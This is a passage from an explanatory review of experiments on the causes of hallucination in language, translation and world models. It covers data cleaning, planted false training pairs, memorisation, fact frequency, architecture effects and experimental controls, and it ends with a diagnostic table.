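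Most of the errors were omissions, though, not fabrications. Added and wrong details together accounted for only 0.17 percentage points of TGen's error rate before cleaning and 0.41 after. For SC-LSTM, they fell slightly, from 12.58 to 11.97. TGen's large improvement therefore shows how data and model can interact, but not that cleaning reduced its fabrications.

The same experiment also tested a nearly perfect reranker. TGen's reranker is its second stage, which estimates how many errors each candidate description contains and picks the best one. After training on the original data, TGen with its learned reranker had an error rate of 4.27%. When the researchers replaced the reranker with the program that scored the final output, the rate fell to 1.80%, so the learned reranker's mistakes accounted for about 2.5 percentage points. The remaining errors occurred mostly because the first stage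 had not produced an error-free candidate.

### Cleaning the dialogues

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) followed up the dialogue study with *FaithDial*, an edited version of part of Wizard of Wikipedia. Crowdworkers changed 84.7% of the responses given in the chatbot's role. In one conversation, a worker had originally answered a question about surfing by saying they loved it. The edited response explains that a bot cannot surf and then gives information from the passage. Of 500 edited responses checked, 94.4% were faithful to the passage, compared with 20.9% in the original dataset.

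The researchers trained T5, a language model, on each version, and human raters judged 200 responses from each trained model. The share of hallucinated responses fell from 55.8% with the original dialogues to 23.2% with the edited ones. When they repeated this with loss truncation, a training method that ignores examples with an unusually high penalty because these are often faulty, the share was 42.5% with the original dialogues and 24.2% with the edited ones.

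Loss truncation therefore improved the result by 13.3 points on the noisy data but made no clear improvement on the clean data, where the one-point difference could be chance. This is expected from a method designed to cope with bad examples. Although the method changes training, how much it helps depends on the data.

T5 hallucinated in 23.2% of its responses after training on data with a hallucination rate of only 5.6%. The two figures come from different rating procedures, so their ratio is approximate. But the gap suggests that very noisy datasets were not the only cause of the amplification in the earlier study.

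The improvement is hard to attribute because the edits both cleaned the data and changed which outputs count as correct. Workers had to make a response admit ignorance when the passage did not answer the question. In a sample of 45 dialogues, about half contained such questions, and in those dialogues workers had rewritten a third of the chatbot's responses to admit not knowing. T5 therefore learned from cleaner examples and from many more examples of abstention at the same time.

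The edited training set was about a third the size of the original, but this is unlikely to explain the improvement, since less data usually makes a model worse. Matching styles between the training and test sets cannot explain all of it either, because T5 hallucinated less on TopicalChat after training on the edited Wizard of Wikipedia dialogues (41.0% of responses) than after training on TopicalChat itself (71.4%).

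An automatic classifier put T5's rate at 46.5% before the edits and 4.3% after them, a much larger fall than the human raters found. The classifier was trained to recognise faithful text partly on the edited responses, so it may have been biased towards their style.

### Planting errors in translation data

An experimenter can also add known errors instead of removing errors. Raunak and colleagues trained German–English translation models on 160,000 sentence pairs, then trained four more, each with 21,000 false pairs added in a different pattern. The table gives the results for translating 21 German sentences into English. The model trained without false pairs did not hallucinate on any of them.

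| False pairs added to the training data | Result on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| Different German sentences, each with a different unrelated translation | 7 hallucinations, none copied from the training data |
| Different German sentences that share 21 unrelated translations | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of training sentences |
| The 21 test sentences, each with 1,000 different unrelated translations | 16 outputs that repeated phrases |
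| The 21 test sentences, each with one unrelated translation repeated 1,000 times | All 21 false translations reproduced |

For a German sentence about an unpleasant situation, the second model produced a sentence about a football player's victory. The third produced a rambling text that kept returning to "in the past". These differences can help with diagnosis. If a system's false output exactly copies an unrelated training sentence, the next step is to search the data for other inputs paired with that sentence. If the output repeats phrases, it is worth looking for one input paired with many conflicting outputs.

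The experiment shows that false pairs can cause these failures, because the researchers added them without changing the architecture or training settings. It does not show how many hallucinations in ordinary systems have this cause. The test was also small, and translating in the other direction produced fewer hallucinations with the first three patterns.

An ordinary quality test would not have revealed the damage. The four noisy models scored between 33.3 and 34.0 on a standard test set, compared with 33.7 for the model without added noise. A developer could conclude from these scores that the data were good enough, even though rare inputs still triggered nonsense.

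Models can also multiply errors when their output becomes training data for another model. Raunak and colleagues used a program to flag suspicious translations, such as an unrelated sentence that appeared as the translation of several inputs. It flagged 41 in the original data, 120 when a model with no added noise retranslated the same sentences, and 688 with the second noise pattern. The program only approximates human judgement, but the rise from 41 to 120 resembles the amplification in the dialogue models.

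### Memorised examples that are correct

In a second experiment, Raunak and colleagues looked for sentence pairs that a model translates well only because they were in its training data. They trained ten models on different random subsets of the data. For each pair, they compared the translations by models that had trained on it with those by models that had not. A large difference meant that the models trained on the pair had memorised it.

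They then put a common word in front of 100 strongly memorised sentences and 100 random ones, trying 30 words. They counted a hallucination when the original translation was acceptable and the new one had almost nothing in common with it. This happened for 51 of the memorised sentences and one of the random ones. With a stricter measure of memorisation, which required the model to reproduce the whole reference translation, the numbers were 8 and 4.

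Some of the most memorised pairs were unusual but correct, such as a line of eating noises and a rule about adding even numbers. Removing false pairs would therefore not remove all the fragile examples. Adding sentences similar to these correct pairs might help, because the model could then learn a pattern instead of one isolated pair.

The comparison does not prove that memorisation causes the fragility, because memorised sentences often had odd or repetitive structures that might themselves cause it. A stronger test would match memorised and ordinary sentences for length and structure, or add similar examples to the training data and check whether the same sentences become more stable.

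### Changing how often facts appear

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) built training sets containing only true statements about films. Each statement listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often statements repeated, they could set the singleton rate to almost any value. They then trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it.

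As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This matches the direction of the singleton-rate bound. Every training statement was true, so false data cannot explain the trend. The structure of the model also contributed. A bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so it can combine the title of one drama with the year of another. Models that used more of the preceding items fabricated less, although their errors still increased with the singleton rate.

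The researchers also tested miscalibration, the other main term in the bound. They kept the singleton rate fixed and made the model overconfident about a few training statements by giving them extra weight. In some cases, giving extra weight to only about 6% of the data halved the rate of false statements.

Suppose the training data contain two dramas, film X from 1994 and film Y from 1999. A bigram model picks each title half the time, outputs "drama", and then picks each year half the time, so half of its statements are false. If the entry for X appears ten times and the entry for Y once, the model picks X and 1994 with a probability of 10/11 each. The probability that the title and year come from different films, making the statement false, is then 2 × 10/11 × 1/11, or 16.5%. Repeating both entries ten times would bring the error rate back to 50%.

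The drawback is that about 91% of the model's statements are now about film X, a bias towards repeated facts that Miao and Kearns warn about. Their method reduces fabrication by making the model's output less representative of the data, so it suits some applications better than others.

They repeated the experiment with larger models and 10,000 invented biographies. At a singleton rate of about 28%, giving extra weight to 5% of the examples late in training cut T5-small's hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while a model trained without the extra weight kept getting slightly more accurate.

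The effect depended on the architecture. Both sizes of T5 hallucinated less when the extra weight came late in training, but both sizes of GPT-2 hallucinated more. Adding the weight early reduced hallucination by 8–10% in GPT-2 but made no lasting difference in T5. Miao and Kearns also found that the numerical relationship between singleton rate, miscalibration and hallucination varied with the type and size of model, so they rely only on its direction.

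### Locating the failure in a world model

A world model predicts what a camera will show after a given action, so that a robot or game-playing program can plan ahead. Hansen and Wang (2026) trained one with 350 million parameters for *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They used simulated tasks, so they could compare every prediction with what actually happened. The predictions failed in three ways, each linked to a different part of the process:

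- The tokeniser, which compresses each video frame into numbers and turns them back into a picture, could replace an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a maze from training.
- The part that predicts the next frame could ignore the action, so that the video continued in much the same way whatever the player did.
- Errors over many predicted frames could lead to impossible events, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong.

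Hansen and Wang attribute all three failures to gaps in the training data. To examine the tokeniser's role, they used ten tasks that were absent from training and compared the picture quality of the predicted videos with that of repeating the last frame. Before further training, the predictions were 12.5 decibels worse than the repeated frame. When they retrained only the prediction part on recordings of random actions, the predictions were still 11.3 decibels worse. When they retrained the tokeniser as well, the predictions were 2.7 decibels better.

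The prediction part could not succeed while the tokeniser gave it the wrong scene. The tokeniser's architecture could represent the new tasks, since its reconstructions improved from about 17 to 38 decibels after training on them. An existing tokeniser trained on far more video scored 36.6 decibels without extra training. These results are good evidence that missing data caused the tokeniser's failure.

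The evidence is weaker for the other two. Sampling the existing tasks more evenly during training made the model more sensitive to actions and improved its predictions by 0.88 decibels, so coverage matters there too. But the researchers did not compare different architectures for the prediction part on the same data, so their results cannot show that a different design would have helped less than better coverage did.

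Better image quality also did not guarantee better planning, so which data count as good coverage depends on what the model is for. Training on recordings in which nobody acted raised the tokeniser's image-quality score to 34.7 decibels but lowered the model's planning score from 0.276 to 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on recordings of people playing raised the planning score to 0.362.

### Testing models that nobody outside can retrain

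Most users of a commercial language model cannot clean its training data or change its architecture, but they can ask it questions that distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* does this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one out. For example, a question might describe someone who could be Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi, then add that the person did not formulate special relativity. The correct answer is Fermi, but the mention of relativity may lead a model to answer Einstein.

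Separate questions test whether a model can recall the facts needed to choose the right scientist. Suppose a model chooses the wrong scientist 100 times but answers the separate questions correctly in 70 of those cases. Missing knowledge cannot explain those 70 errors, but the other 30 could have a structural cause or a data cause. Given only the two names to choose from, models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families chose wrongly in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. They made many of these errors despite answering the separate questions correctly.

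The paper attributes the errors to associations that are much more common in training text than the fact needed for the answer. If so, this is another interaction, because the common statements about Einstein are true but the model gives them too much weight in this context. The results are consistent with this explanation, but the experiment does not test it directly because it does not vary how often the associations appear in training.

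Questions about invented subjects give even more control. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tests four language models with questions about people and things that do not exist. No training data could contain the answers, so every specific answer is a fabrication and the only correct response is a refusal. Differences in fabrication rate therefore cannot come from some models having learned more of the answers. The test measures only how models respond to missing facts, not how often they lack facts that users need.

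*HalluWorld* (2026) defines small artificial worlds in full and controls which parts the model can observe. Leading models made few mistakes about facts they could observe directly, but they had difficulty tracking changes over several steps and predicting their consequences. More reasoning did not generally solve this. When a model has all the information it needs, such errors suggest a problem in how it processes that information, though they could still reflect a lack of similar examples in training.

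### Confounds and controls

Cleaning usually makes the dataset smaller, so a useful control is to remove the same number of examples at random. Suppose a model fabricates 40% of the time when trained on the full dataset, 44% after losing a random 30% of it, and 30% after cleaning that removes the same number of examples. Removing faulty examples rather than random ones lowered the rate by 14 points. Comparing the cleaned dataset only with the full one would show a drop of 10 points, which understates the benefit because the loss of data raised the rate by 4 points.

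Cleaning can also change the variety and style of the data. In the restaurant experiment, the cleaned training set was 20% smaller but had 8,362 distinct lists of details instead of 4,862, so the models may have benefited from variety as well as accuracy. *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (2021) reports that a model trained on filtered data wrote factual but very disfluent text on one noisy dataset. Measuring fluency and completeness as well as fabrication can reveal such problems.

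New models often differ from old ones in training data as well as architecture. If a company replaces one language model with another and fabrication falls from 25% to 8%, the cause may be a better architecture, more recent training text or different post-training. Training both architectures from scratch on the same data avoids this problem but is expensive.

An unusual input can expose either kind of fault, as when the medical translation models failed on religious texts. One experiment adds religious texts to the training data to test for poor coverage. Another keeps the medical data but changes the training method to test for exposure bias. Both changes may help. Lamba and colleagues accept that their data, training and inference categories overlap, because incomplete data can combine with unstable decoding.

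The same model can also produce different results when training starts from different random numbers. Dušek and colleagues averaged their results over five training runs. If a change lowers fabrication by 3 points but repeated runs of the same system differ by 5 points, a single comparison cannot show that the change helped.

The next table matches common test results with their most likely causes. Each cause is provisional until the test in the last column confirms it.

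| Test result | Likeliest cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning lowers fabrication far more than removing random examples | Errors in the training data | Clean one type of error at a time |
| Fabrication persists on clean data, but another model trained on the same data avoids it | The model family or the way it trains | Train for longer, then change one part of the architecture |
| Several different models fabricate on the same inputs after cleaning | A missing fact or a task that forces an answer | Supply the fact, then separately allow abstention |
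| Fabrication falls when training repeats the relevant facts | Facts too rare in the data | Ask about facts that are still rare or absent |
| The system fabricates more often than its training examples do | Decoding, pretraining or the training objective | Change the decoding rule without retraining |
| False outputs are exact copies of unrelated training sentences | Wrongly paired training examples | Find every input paired with those sentences |
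| The model knows each fact separately but gives a wrong combined answer | Failure to use available knowledge | Put the facts in the prompt and allow written steps |
| A perfect version of one component removes the fabrication | Errors in that component | Retrain it on more data, then try another design on the same data |
| Fabrication occurs only on unusual inputs | Poor coverage, possibly combined with a structural weakness | Add similar examples, then separately change the model |
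| The output hardly changes when the input does | Too little use of the input | Retrain with a different objective on the same data |
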